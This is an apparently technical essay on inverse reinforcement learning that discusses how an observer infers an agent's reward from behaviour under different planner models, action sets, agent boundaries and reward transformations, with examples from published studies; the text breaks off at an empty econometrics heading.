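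Evans and colleagues distinguish a Naive agent, which doesn't expect to change its mind, from a Sophisticated agent, which does and plans around it. In their example, the shortest route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. A Naive agent that prefers the café takes this route and gives in when it gets close to the donut shop. A Sophisticated agent with the same preference takes a longer route to avoid temptation. Another branch of the donut shop is nearer the starting point, so the Naive agent's route is inefficient whichever place it prefers.

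Their program starts with equal probabilities over ranges of preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise levels and types of agent, and uses Bayes' rule to update them all together. In one test, the agent ended up at the donut shop twice and took the long way to the café once. The program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the agent preferring the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

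The evidence that the agent prefers the option it chose less often is thin, though the conclusion seems sensible. The figure of 0.59 would be higher under a prior that made high noise less likely. Evans and colleagues checked the conclusion against the judgements of 50 people, 54% of whom agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, so an even split is within the range. They used human judgement as the standard because there was no independent way to know the right answer. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the test measures whether the program shares people's normative assumptions.

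False beliefs add more possible explanations for the agent's behaviour. If a noodle shop near the long route is closed, the agent may have gone that way because it wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. The program can't tell this from a wish to avoid donuts unless it knows what the agent believed. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model limited planning in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. They infer goals from agents that plan a little, act, and then plan again, so even a failed attempt can reveal what the agent was trying to do.

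### When a bias helps the observer

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased agent's reward is often easier to infer than a rational agent's, if the observer knows the bias. They created biased agents by changing one part of the calculation a rational planner uses to value each state. Reducing the discount factor or the number of steps considered makes the agent short-sighted. Changing the transition probabilities makes it optimistic, pessimistic or too confident of its control over events. Other changes make it noisy, averse to losses, or interested only in the best moment of an experience.

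The experiments used simulated agents because checking the inferred rewards requires knowing the true ones, and finding a real person's true rewards requires assumptions about their biases. The tests covered 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions each, and the observer knew the agent's bias exactly. After 30 observed steps, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting at which the observer learned more about the reward than from a rational agent.

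In a gridworld example, a rational agent walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. An agent that looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward if it is worth 1, so its behaviour reveals that reward's value, while the rational agent's does not. Short-sightedness also helped the observer in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Chan and colleagues measured the observer's error as the average negative logarithm of the probability she gave to the true function, which is 1.386 if she considers all four equally likely. The error was 0.690 when the driver looked three steps ahead, but 1.383 when the driver looked seven ahead, because the seven-step driver behaved much the same under all four functions.

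The benefit depends on knowing the bias. If the observer takes the short-sighted agent for a Boltzmann-rational one, she concludes that the distant reward can't be much better than the near one. In several of Chan and colleagues' tests, this mistake left the observer worse off than if she had ignored the behaviour and kept her prior. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias without its strength still worked better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. So a list of biases can be useful even if it is only roughly right, provided the agent's real bias resembles one on the list.

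### Learning the bias from examples

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the agent's planner from data instead of listing biases. This can't work without assumptions, so they assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. They also assumed either that the observer knows the agent's reward function on some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal.

Their planner was a value iteration network, a neural network built to imitate the repeated calculation that finds the value of each state. In the version with known rewards, they first trained the network to turn 7,000 reward functions into the agent's observed policies. They then held the network fixed and, for each of 1,000 other policies, adjusted the reward function until the network reproduced the behaviour. In the other version, they first trained the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the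 network and the reward functions together to fit 8,000 policies of the biased agent.

They tested both versions on random 14 by 14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares. They used six kinds of agent, each with and without noise: optimal, Naive, Sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that one obtains by planning optimally with the inferred reward function, averaged over the six agents in each group.

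| Planner assumed or learned | Agents without noise | Noisy agents | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to be optimal | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network trained to be Boltzmann-rational | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network learned from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network learned from a near-optimal start | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Network learned without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
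| Exact calculation for an optimal agent | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But for agents without noise, the learned networks did no better than a network trained to be optimal, and an exact calculation based on the false assumption of optimality did better than any of them. Shah and colleagues concluded that the harm from replacing exact planning with a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. This is true for the agents without noise, but not for most of the noisy ones, where the exact calculation often failed badly.

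The 2.6% result matters most for a definition. The method used the same network and data as in the row above and dropped only the assumption that the agent is close to optimal. Without that assumption, the method recovered almost nothing of value, as one would expect if a change in the planner can offset any change in the reward function.

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner and trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks where the rewards were known. On Shah and colleagues' test, the network matched or beat the version with known rewards for every kind of agent. They also proved that, with enough data and under some technical conditions, the method makes the best possible use of the observed behaviour.

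The network can even learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt to achieve the goal. In one experiment, a simulated robot arm only reached towards the place where an object should go, without picking the object up. A second arm, trained on the rewards inferred from these gestures, covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the gestures made no progress. The network can also learn from its training examples to reverse behaviour that is consistently backwards. It can therefore infer rewards as easily from an agent that minimises reward as from one that maximises it, provided that the training examples come with the right rewards.

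That condition is hard to meet for a trained system whose objective is in doubt. The method needs many examples of the same kind of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. Designers have plenty of behaviour, but the only rewards they know are the ones they used in training. If they used those as labels, they would be assuming that there is no reward-result gap, when they wanted to find out whether there is one.

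### Planners that change

Shah and colleagues' assumption that the agent always plans in the same way is also strong. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns human feedback used to train AI systems, criticises earlier methods for setting a person's level of rationality for a whole scenario instead of for each response. If a scenario tends to trigger a bias, such methods give less weight to every response to it, including those from people who avoided the bias.

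An agent that is still learning also changes how it acts. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from two classes of learner. A no-regret learner may act in any way, as long as its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A Boltzmann learner acts on its current estimates with a fixed β, and those estimates approach the true values.

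An observer can learn which actions are best by watching a no-regret learner. She only has to predict that the best action in each state is the one the learner last took there. She can't learn how much better those actions are, because for any inference method there is some no-regret learner for which the total error grows in proportion to time. With a Boltzmann learner she can recover the values themselves, roughly because the frequencies of its actions reveal the differences between the values.

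### Which planners to allow

"Perfect" can therefore mean unlimited data and faultless calculation only relative to a class of planners. If the definition allows a class P, the feasible reward set becomes

{ R : p(R) = π for some p in P }

If P contains only the maximiser, always turning right still implies l ≥ c. If P also contains the minimiser, any values of l and c are consistent with that behaviour. Adding planners to P can only enlarge the set of rewards consistent with the behaviour, so a definition that is more realistic about bias tends to be less informative, unless it also states how probable each planner is.

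One way to define a class is to limit the agent's loss. This excludes the minimiser, which loses as much as possible, and so settles the sign of the reward without listing any biases. It does not exclude the bottle-cap objective, because an agent that maximises that objective loses nothing.

A formal definition has to state its assumptions about how agents pursue goals, even if it defines only a behavioral objective, which is what a system appears to be optimising. Nobody would say that an agent walking to the library appears to hate libraries and to be bad at avoiding them, so it is reasonable to treat some planners as more plausible than others. But that judgement relies on a shared sense of what ordinary pursuit of a goal looks like, which is a normative assumption. The definition can't simply refer to the agent's true planner instead, because, as Skalse and Abate point out, a complete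 account of how human preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

The choice of planner class P also affects what designers conclude about the agent that goes to the café because its training stalled. The feasible set includes the training reward if P includes planners that never discovered what is at the end of the right-hand road, but excludes it if P includes only planners that know both roads and usually take the better one.

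## How the set of actions is fixed

An agent that never discovered the right-hand road behaves the same as one that had no right-hand road to take. The observer could represent this limit in the agent's planner or in its list of options. In most work on inverse reinforcement learning, however, the list is given as part of the problem. Skalse and Abate take the states and actions as known, because a policy maps one to the other, but say so only in a footnote. Their earlier paper also defines the candidate reward functions over a given set of states and actions. The list therefore limits both what the observer can record and which explanations she can express. If she treats going through either of two library doors as the same action, she can't express the explanation that the agent likes the left door.

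This causes no problem when someone has designed the controls. A simulated robot that can move one square in any of eight directions has eight actions because a programmer defined them, and everything it does is made up of those eight. A tree has no such list, so its action could be growing a branch, turning a leaf or opening a pore, and there is no biological reason to pick one of these as the unit of choice. A neural network does have a defined output, but the output is a row of numbers, and other software determines what happens as a result.

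### Two doors to the library

Suppose that two doors at the junction lead right, to the library, and one leads left, to the café. The agent is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, it likes the two places equally, and each door is a separate action. It uses each door a third of the time and so goes right two times in three. An observer who counts only two actions, left and right, takes the odds of 2 to 1 as evidence of a preference:

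9(l − c) = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, so l − c ≈ 0.077

The two-lane road discussed earlier changed the size of the preference the observer inferred, but here she infers a preference in an agent that has none. With n doors on the right, she infers that l − c is (ln n)/9, which grows without limit as n increases. With a hundred doors, she infers 0.51, the same figure she would infer for an agent that has one door on each side and turns right 99% of the time.

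The number of doors makes no difference under the optimal model, which implies l = c for any agent that sometimes goes each way.

Maximal causal entropy is even more sensitive than Boltzmann rationality, because the agent also gets a bonus for options it will have later. Suppose there is one door on each side, the agent has three equivalent actions at each step in the library and two in the café, and α = 10. Even with l = c, it turns right 97% of the time. An observer who thinks there are two actions in each building will infer that the library is worth about 4 more per step. A Boltzmann-rational agent's choice of door would be unaffected, since extra copies of an action don't raise the value of the best one.

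Continuous actions can't be counted, but the choice of scale creates the same difficulty. Suppose an agent drives a mile and is indifferent between all speeds from 10 to 60 miles per hour. If its action is a speed, chosen uniformly at random, it exceeds 35 miles per hour half the time. If its action is a journey time, chosen uniformly from one to six minutes, it exceeds 35 only 14% of the time. An observer who sees the first pattern but models the action as a journey time will conclude that the agent likes to go fast.

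### Red buses and blue buses

Economists know the problem of the doors as the red-bus/blue-bus problem. A commuter takes a car half the time and a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. One would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time and to split the other half between the buses, but a softmax model predicts that each of the three options gets a third of the trips.

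*LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) traces the difficulty to R. Duncan Luce's rule for choices among distinct options, in which an option's probability is its desirability divided by the total desirability of all the options. The Boltzmann model is this rule with exponentiated reward as desirability. A robot's possible movements form a continuum, so nearly every movement has close neighbours, and some have many more than others.

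Their correction divides each option's weight by the amount of similar company it has:

P(x) ∝ exp(R(x)) / Σ_y s(x, y)

Here s(x, y) measures how similar options x and y are, using features such as a path's length or its distance from an obstacle. At the junction, let s be 1 between a door and itself and 0 between the left-hand door and either right-hand door. If the two right-hand doors have a similarity of 1, each gets half the weight of the left-hand door, and an indifferent agent goes right half the time. If their similarity is 0, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann model and the agent goes right two times in three. If it is 0.5, the agent goes right 57% of the time.

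Bobu and colleagues tested the idea on 77 people who chose paths around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Another group saw the same grid with two more paths on the right, with the same length and number of turns. From the first result, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23% of this group will go left, and the corrected model predicts 47.5%. The actual figure was 41%, which differs significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the corrected model's, although with 37 people in the group the sampling error is about 8 points. People also favoured one of the three right-hand paths over its neighbours, which neither model predicted.

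The correction also changes what an observer infers. Under the Boltzmann model, a demonstration with many close alternatives counts for much less than an unusual one, because the alternatives all appear in the denominator and lower its probability. In simulations with known rewards, Bobu and colleagues found that inference with each model was more accurate when the demonstrator followed that model. The correction therefore improves inference about people if they do choose as the corrected model assumes, but it could worsen inference about an agent that treats every door separately.

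In another experiment, twelve people guided a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug. The arm could take too many paths to list, so the researchers drew samples of between 10 and 1,000 alternatives and checked whether different samples led to the same conclusion. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, and the observer had one person's demonstration and 100 or fewer alternatives, the corrected model gave more consistent answers than the Boltzmann model. With 300 or more alternatives, there was no difference. When the researchers pooled all twelve demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. They suspect that the few unusual demonstrations dominated its conclusions every time, which would make those conclusions consistent but not necessarily correct.

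In a definition, the correction replaces one stipulation with another. Bobu and colleagues treat paths with the same features as practically equivalent because the features include everything the reward depends on. But what the reward depends on is part of what the observer is trying to find out, so the observer can't assume that two doors are duplicates before knowing whether the agent cares which one it uses.

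An experimenter can sometimes test this instead of stipulating it, by adding a third door on the right and watching whether the agent goes right more often. If it goes right just as often as before, it treats the right-hand doors as one option. If the odds of going right rise from 2:1 to 3:1, it treats them as separate options. She must already know that doors are the kind of thing the agent chooses.

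### Choice sets

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give the list of options a formal place of its own. They wanted one framework for all the ways in which a robot might learn what a person wants, and they describe each as a choice from a choice set C, the options the person could have taken. A grounding function ψ gives the robot trajectory (or distribution over trajectories) that each option stands for. If a highly rational person picks option x*, the robot can conclude that

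r(ψ(x*)) ≥ r(ψ(x)) for every x in C

where r is the reward of a trajectory. For a less rational person, the probability of each option has the usual softmax form, with the sum running over C.

Suppose a person's choice set contains two options, switching the robot off and doing nothing. Switching it off corresponds to the trajectory in which the robot stays where it is from then on, and doing nothing corresponds to the one in which it carries on as planned. If the person switches it off, the robot can infer that they prefer the first trajectory. If switching it off were the only option, the robot could infer nothing about the reward from that choice.

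Sometimes the robot doesn't need to see any action. If a paved path and a spotless carpet in a room lead to the same place, people have evidently kept off the carpet. Jeon and colleagues treat the room's state as a choice from all the states it could have been in.

A person comparing two recordings sees both, so the choice set is explicit. In a demonstration the set is implicit, and the robot assumes that the person could have demonstrated any trajectory. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set is risky because nobody observes it and the robot may have it wrong.

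It is also unclear how far the set extends. Someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to push its arm aside or tell it what to do. Jeon and colleagues propose treating the kind of feedback as a choice in its own right, so that switching the robot off is evidence that no milder correction would have been enough. This reasoning is sensible, but there is no natural point at which to stop adding alternatives. The person could also have called a colleague or left the room, and each addition to C changes what can be inferred from switching the robot off.

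### What happens when the set is wrong

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what a robot infers about a person's reward when it assumes the wrong set of options for that person. They considered only cases in which the person's choice is in both the real set and the assumed one, because a choice outside the assumed set would immediately show that the assumed set was wrong.

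They sort these cases by whether the best option across both sets was actually available to the person, and by how the two sets overlap. The junction example shows why both matter. Suppose the reward per step is 3 at the library, 2 at the café, 1 at the park and 0 at a bus station, and the agent takes the best road open to it.

- All four roads are open, but the observer knows only of those to the library and the park. She infers that the library beats the park, which is true but incomplete.
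- Only the roads to the library and the park are open, but she thinks all four are. She infers that the library is the best of the four, which is true, although the agent never had a chance to reject the café.
- The library road is closed, the agent goes to the café, and she thinks all four roads are open. She is right that the café beats the park and the station, and wrong that it beats the library.
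- Only the roads to the park and the station are open, so the agent goes to the park. She thinks it could have gone to the library, the café or the park. Everything she infers is false, because the agent has picked the worst option on her list.

If an agent always picks its best option, assuming the wrong choice set leads to false conclusions exactly when that set includes an option better than any the agent really had.

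Freedman and colleagues measured the effect in four 20 by 20 grids with lava and a goal. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in the real choice set, and a robot that assumed Boltzmann rationality inferred how much the person minded lava and delay. Regret is the reward lost by planning with the preferences the robot inferred instead of those it would have inferred with the right choice set. It can be negative, since a wrong choice set sometimes leads to a better inference.

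| Who has the best option | How the assumed set differs from the real one | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Person and assumed set | Leaves options out | 0.04 |
| Person and assumed set | Adds options | −0.04 |
| Person and assumed set | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| Assumed set only | Adds options | 0.228 |
| Assumed set only | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes about the choice set made no difference to what the robot did. The mean in the last row comes from a few cases with high regret. Each row had 24 cases, and the worst in the last row, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of that row's mean. In an example of this kind, the person had only two routes, both bad, and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, so the robot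 inferred that the person preferred long routes through lava.

The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 differ only in sign because swapping the two sets turns one kind of case into the other and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that the expected regret is zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and each pair of sets is as likely one way round as the other. This requires mistakes in both directions to be equally common, which somebody studying an unfamiliar system has no reason to expect.

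A small mistake can also cause large regret. In a fifth grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because most people stop when they reach a goal. The robot also allowed for a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. That one extra route led to a regret of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large set. A definition could take this to the limit and count every physically possible action as an option. The case in the last row of the table could then never occur, because the assumed set would leave nothing out. But a limited agent can rarely take the best physically possible action, so most cases would fall in the fourth row, where the observer mistakes what the agent can't do for what it doesn't want. A stone that could have rolled towards the cheese would again seem to prefer staying where it is.

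### Options the agent doesn't know about

In Freedman and colleagues' main example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy wrapping and a cheap, dull packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the expensive packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she prefers flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

Nothing physical prevented the shopper from buying the cheap packet. One can define the choice set as everything an agent could have done, in which case the robot is right and must attribute the purchase to preference or error. Another definition includes only what the agent was in a position to consider, which leaves out the cheap packet. This second definition predicts better, since the shopper will presumably switch once somebody points the cheap packet out. But it makes the choice set depend on what the agent knows, which an outside observer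 usually can't see.

*Pointing it out* is itself an experiment that can help. If the agent at the junction keeps going to the café after somebody has shown it the library, ignorance no longer explains the behaviour. (It might still have forgotten the way.)

An agent may also know its options but be wrong about where they lead. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) addresses this problem for people who compare short recordings of behaviour. It models a person as scoring each recording by the rewards in it plus the value she believes the final situation has. Suppose a recording ends as the agent starts down the right-hand road. Someone who thinks the road leads to the library will rate the recording highly, and someone who thinks the road ends in a ditch will not, even if both love libraries. An observer who looked only at the rewards within the recording would conclude that the two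 want different things. By estimating the believed values separately from the rewards, the method recovered the same reward function from two people who shared goals but held different beliefs. However, it relies on an explicit choice set, so neither person could overlook a recording the way the shopper overlooked the peanuts.

### Where the agent ends

Before listing a system's actions, we have to decide which part of the world is the system. In a discussion under the forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?*, Edouard Harris proposed defining perfect inverse reinforcement learning by unlimited experiments on an agent. He first split the world into an agent and an environment, then imagined putting the same agent into every possible environment. One of the conditions he listed for this is that the states and actions stay the same throughout.

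Another commenter objected to separating the agent from its environment. They argued that an agent can't exist without its environment, so the idea of moving "its" atoms into another world is at best a useful fiction. In their view, agents and environments exist only in our maps of the world. They added that anyone who asks what "I" am optimising for will have trouble saying exactly where "I" stops.

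A third participant worried, more practically, that a framework which relies heavily on the boundary will be artificial and fragile. The example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI predicts everything in its environment but has to plan its own future actions instead of predicting them. It can't count its future self as part of the environment, because the model requires the environment to be computable and AIXI isn't. As a result, it can plan only up to some arbitrary date, which is odd for a model of unlimited intelligence. Game theory has a similar weakness, because a game comes with a list of its players, whereas a real AI system would have to work out which things around it are agents.

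Harris agreed that any boundary is arbitrary and said he wouldn't base an alignment strategy on one. But he argued that without a boundary, nobody can say what a mesa-objective is the objective of. Anyone defining a mesa-objective is already using a map, he said, so the use of a map can't be an objection to a particular definition. The third participant largely accepted this, and added that whoever controls a training process controls both the agent and its environment during training, so the distinction between them causes no trouble there.

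By the end they disagreed mainly about how optimistic to be. Harris seems to be right for the purpose of a definition, since a definition may stipulate a boundary as long as it states which one. One can then check the charge of fragility by measuring how much the inferred reward changes when the boundary moves. Harris proposed something similar, which was to draw a boundary in an isolated system, look for objectives that fit, then repeat this with a different boundary and see whether any pattern persists.

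For a toy car at the junction, we can draw the boundary at the wheels, so that the actions are turning left and turning right, or around the controller, so that the actions are the signals it sends. The choice makes no difference if each signal produces a different movement. Even if the wires are crossed, an observer who knows the wiring only has to relabel the actions. But the choice matters if two of the controller's three signals turn the wheels right. A controller that picks signals at random will then turn right two times in three, which is the same problem as with the two doors.

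### A causal test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, offer a way to use evidence to choose an agent's boundaries. They say that researchers who use causal models to study AI safety often assume which parts of the model are agents. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it behaves if its actions had different effects, and use this definition to build an algorithm for finding agents in empirical data.

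At the junction, the test is to swap the café and the library and see whether the behavior changes. Anything with a fixed habit of turning right fails, as does a toy car with jammed wheels. A bottle cap also fails, because it does the same thing whatever the consequences. A definition that adopted this test could therefore say that bottle caps have no behavioral objective, instead of giving them the objective of behaving like bottle caps.

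To test whether a system would act differently if its actions had other effects, the experimenter must already have variables that describe the actions and the effects, and some way to learn what would happen if the link between them changed. The test can show that the turn at the junction is an agent's action. It can't show by itself whether the turn is a choice among two options or three, since an agent that counts doors and one that counts directions would both respond to the swap.

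A definition based on the test would also have to specify how long the system gets to adapt. After the swap, a network with fixed weights may keep turning right, although it would turn left if its designers retrained it. The system looks like an agent if the definition counts the training process as part of it, but otherwise it seems to act from habit.

### Tokens, messages and tool calls

A language model's action could be defined as a token, a message or a tool call. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step, the network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and a sampling program picks a token and adds it to the text. When developers connect the model to tools, some of the text consists of instructions for other software, such as to search the web or delete a file.

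A language model's set of actions is clearest when each action is a token. The vocabulary lists every option, and an observer with access to the network can read off the exact probability of each one, even after text that the model would never write. She can therefore determine the whole policy, which she could not expect to do for almost any other system.

The difficulty is that at this level the noisy models explain everything. Whatever the probabilities are, as long as none is zero, the maximal causal entropy model fits them exactly with the reward

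R(s, a) = α log π(a | s)

where s is the text so far and a is the next token. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0, so the soft value of every future state is zero. Each token's soft value is then just its reward, and the softmax turns α log π back into π. This is the bottle-cap objective again, in a form suited to a noisy agent. To infer anything more, the observer has to restrict what the reward may depend on.

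Whole messages are closer to what people usually mean by a model's actions, but there are too many to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Many are different wordings of the same answer, which makes them duplicates in the red-bus sense.

Suppose a model can answer a question with "Yes" or with any of 20 wordings that begin with "No", and all 21 messages earn the same reward. The share of negative answers depends on the unit and on the noise model:

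| Noise model | Unit of action | Share of "No" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | Message | 95% |
| Boltzmann-rational | Token | 50% |
| Maximal causal entropy, no discounting | Token | 95% |

If each action is a whole message, 20 of the 21 equally good options are negative, so the Boltzmann-rational model gives a negative answer with probability 20/21. If each action is a single token, the model starts with "Yes" or "No" equally often, because the best continuation of each has the same value. Under maximal causal entropy, starting with "No" has a higher value because it leaves more wordings to choose from, so the result is the same as for whole messages.

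An observer who sees the model say "Yes" half the time will therefore conclude that it is indifferent if she assumes that it chooses tokens Boltzmann-rationally with β = 1. If she assumes that it chooses whole messages in the same way, she will conclude that "Yes" is worth ln 20, or about 3, more than each way of saying no.

She could group messages by meaning, so that there are only two answers. Jeon and colleagues do something like this for instructions to a robot, using a grounding function that maps each instruction to the trajectories that comply with it. They also show that the alternatives matter, because a robot that stands still complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so. Grouping works well there because instructions are equivalent when the same trajectories comply with them. For a chatbot's answers, somebody has to judge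 which ones mean the same, and a model might choose between answers based on differences that the judge ignores, such as politeness.

Tool calls look more like a robot's controls. Developers write the list of tools, and the calls have effects outside the conversation. Those effects are often what an observer most wants to predict. In Kim and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, the task gave the demonstrators a short list of actions, which were calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". The task also supplied a short list when Arghal and colleagues judged a language model by its moves on a grid.

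Outside such tasks, the available actions are harder to list. A search tool accepts any text, and a single tool that runs code can do nearly anything a computer can. The model can also answer without using a tool, ask the user a question or refuse. An observer who leaves out these options may conclude that the model prefers one tool to another, when the call was only better than giving up. If a tool wasn't working, or the model missed it in a long list, the observer may make the same mistake as the robot in the peanut example.

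The inferred preference also depends on where the observer draws the agent's boundary. Operators can usually set a sampling temperature, which divides the scores before the softmax. Suppose a model picks one of two options 60% of the time. If the operator halves the temperature, the share rises to 69%. An observer who treats the network alone as the agent sees the same scores and infers the same preference. If the observer includes the sampling program in the agent and keeps β fixed, the inferred preference doubles. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the option with the highest score, and no finite rewards fit this behavior under the Boltzmann-rational model.

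Kenton and colleagues' test might help choose the unit of action. An experimenter could swap the functions of two tools, update their descriptions, and see whether the model changes which one it calls. If it does, the tool call is a reasonable unit, because the model's choice depends on what the call does. If it keeps calling the same tool name as before the swap, it has a habit of writing certain words, which a reward for outcomes would explain badly. The same model may well respond to consequences in one task and repeat familiar words in another, in which case no single unit will suit all of its behaviour.

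## Reward functions that fit the same behaviour, and rules for choosing one

Even when the observer has settled on a list of actions and knows exactly how the agent turns rewards into behaviour, several reward functions will usually fit the agent's policy. The forum commenter's third question was how to choose among them. The answer depends on which reward functions fit, and on whether it matters which one the observer picks.

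### Four ways to change a reward function

The simplest change is positive scaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. For example, scaling by 100 turns l = 2 and c = 1 into l = 200 and c = 100.

Redistribution over next states changes the rewards for the places an action can lead to, but keeps their average the same. An earlier example replaced a reward of 10 for arriving at the end of an icy road with a reward of 8 for setting out. Redistribution also allows any change to the reward for a step that can never happen. Nobody can walk straight from the café to the library, so a reward of a million for doing so makes no difference.

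Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), the potential, and changes the reward of every transition to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At the junction, let l = 2 and c = 1. Give the library a potential of −20 and the other two states a potential of 0. Walking into the library now costs 0.9 × 20 = 18, and each step inside pays an extra 20 − 18 = 2, so l rises to 4. In effect, the library has introduced an entrance fee of 18 and become twice as pleasant. The value of going right is

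−18 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.9² × 4 + … = −18 + 36 = 18

which is the same as when the library was free and paid 2 per step. The café road is still worth 9.

This works for any potentials and any path. The terms added along a path are γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), then γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and so on. In the sum, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), so the return of every policy from a given starting state changes by the same amount. Adding a constant k to all rewards is a special case, in which every state has the potential −k/(1 − γ).

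The widest class of changes preserves the optimal actions and nothing else. Choose any number ψ(s) as the new value of each state, and then choose rewards such that

E[ R′(s, a, s′) + γψ(s′) ] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Every other action falls short, by as much as one likes. For example, l = 2 and c = 1 can become l = 2 and c = −50. Setting ψ to zero everywhere gives the optimal actions an expected reward of zero and all others a negative one, which is the bottle-cap objective again.

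Skalse and Abate prove that this list is complete. Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by scaling, shaping and redistribution. They have the same optimal policies exactly when they differ by a change of the widest kind.

### What each behavioural model hides

The table shows which changes an observer could detect from the agent's policy, if her behavioural model is correct and she knows β or α.

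| Change | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximal causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Redistribution over next states | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Positive scaling | Hidden | Visible | Visible |
| Other changes that keep the optimal actions | Hidden | Visible | Visible |

The two noisy models leave the same ambiguity in the reward because both use a softmax. The odds between two actions determine the difference between their Q-values but not the Q-values themselves. The observer can therefore give each state any value and calculate rewards to match. With n states and m actions in each, she must find nm expected rewards, but the policy supplies only n(m − 1) independent numbers. That leaves one unknown per state, its potential.

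Noise in an agent's choices helps the observer only if the noise depends on the rewards. If an agent takes the best road 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, its policy contains no more information about the rewards than an optimal agent's, because one could work out either policy from the other.

Under the noisy models, as calculated earlier, an agent that turns right 71% of the time must have l − c = 1 if rewards depend only on the state, which rules out entrance fees. If rewards may depend on transitions, the same policy also fits c = 1 and l = 4 with an entrance fee of 18, so l − c = 3. The policy then determines only that the library road is worth 9 more in total.

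### When a tie does harm

A tie is harmless for a given purpose if all the tied reward functions lead to the same result. For someone who will use the inferred reward in the same environment, a free library and one with a fee are interchangeable. Under either noisy model, all remaining ties are of this kind. Under the optimal model, they are harmless for someone who only wants to do the task as well as the agent, but usually not for someone who must choose between second-best options. One exception is when the agent treats the library and the café as equally good and never goes to the park, because then only one ranking of the three is possible.

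Ties can become harmful when the environment changes, for the same reason that a slightly wrong discount factor could mislead the observer. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the free library is worth 8, the café 4 and the library with the fee −18 + 16 = −2. An optimal agent would keep going to the library if it were free but switch to the café if there were a fee, and the observer could not have predicted which from the agent's behaviour at 0.9.

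If the transition probabilities change instead, potential shaping remains harmless, because the potentials cancel along any path. Redistribution, however, can change which action is optimal. On the icy road, the reward of 1,000 for reaching the library and the penalty of 4,000 for the ditch cancelled out on average. If the council grits the road and the agent reaches the library 90% of the time instead of 80%, these two terms add 500 to the value of turning right, or subtract 500 if their signs are reversed. Both reward functions fit everything the agent did on the icy road, but they make opposite turns optimal on the gritted one.

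Skalse and Abate prove that this can always happen. Their theorem covers every behavioural model whose output is unaffected by redistribution, including the three standard ones. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, every feasible reward set contains pairs of reward functions whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. Reward functions at a distance of 1 rank the policies in opposite orders. A parallel theorem covers changes to the discount factor for models whose output is unaffected by potential shaping, except in environments where the agent's actions don't affect where it goes.

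Keeping the change to the environment small doesn't help, because the rewards can be arbitrarily large. A sensible observer would avoid such extreme reward functions, but only because she prefers moderate rewards, not because of anything in the agent's behaviour. Any confidence she has about the new environment therefore depends on how she chose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well, or on restrictions she imposed beforehand.

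Allowing rewards on states only is one such restriction. It rules out entrance fees but not all harmful ties. A reward at the junction adds the same amount to both roads, so we can't infer it from the agent's choice. But it can change the best behaviour if somebody then builds a path from the library back to the junction. With 5 at the junction and 2 in the library, the agent would do best to walk back and forth between them.

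### The same theorem in econometrics

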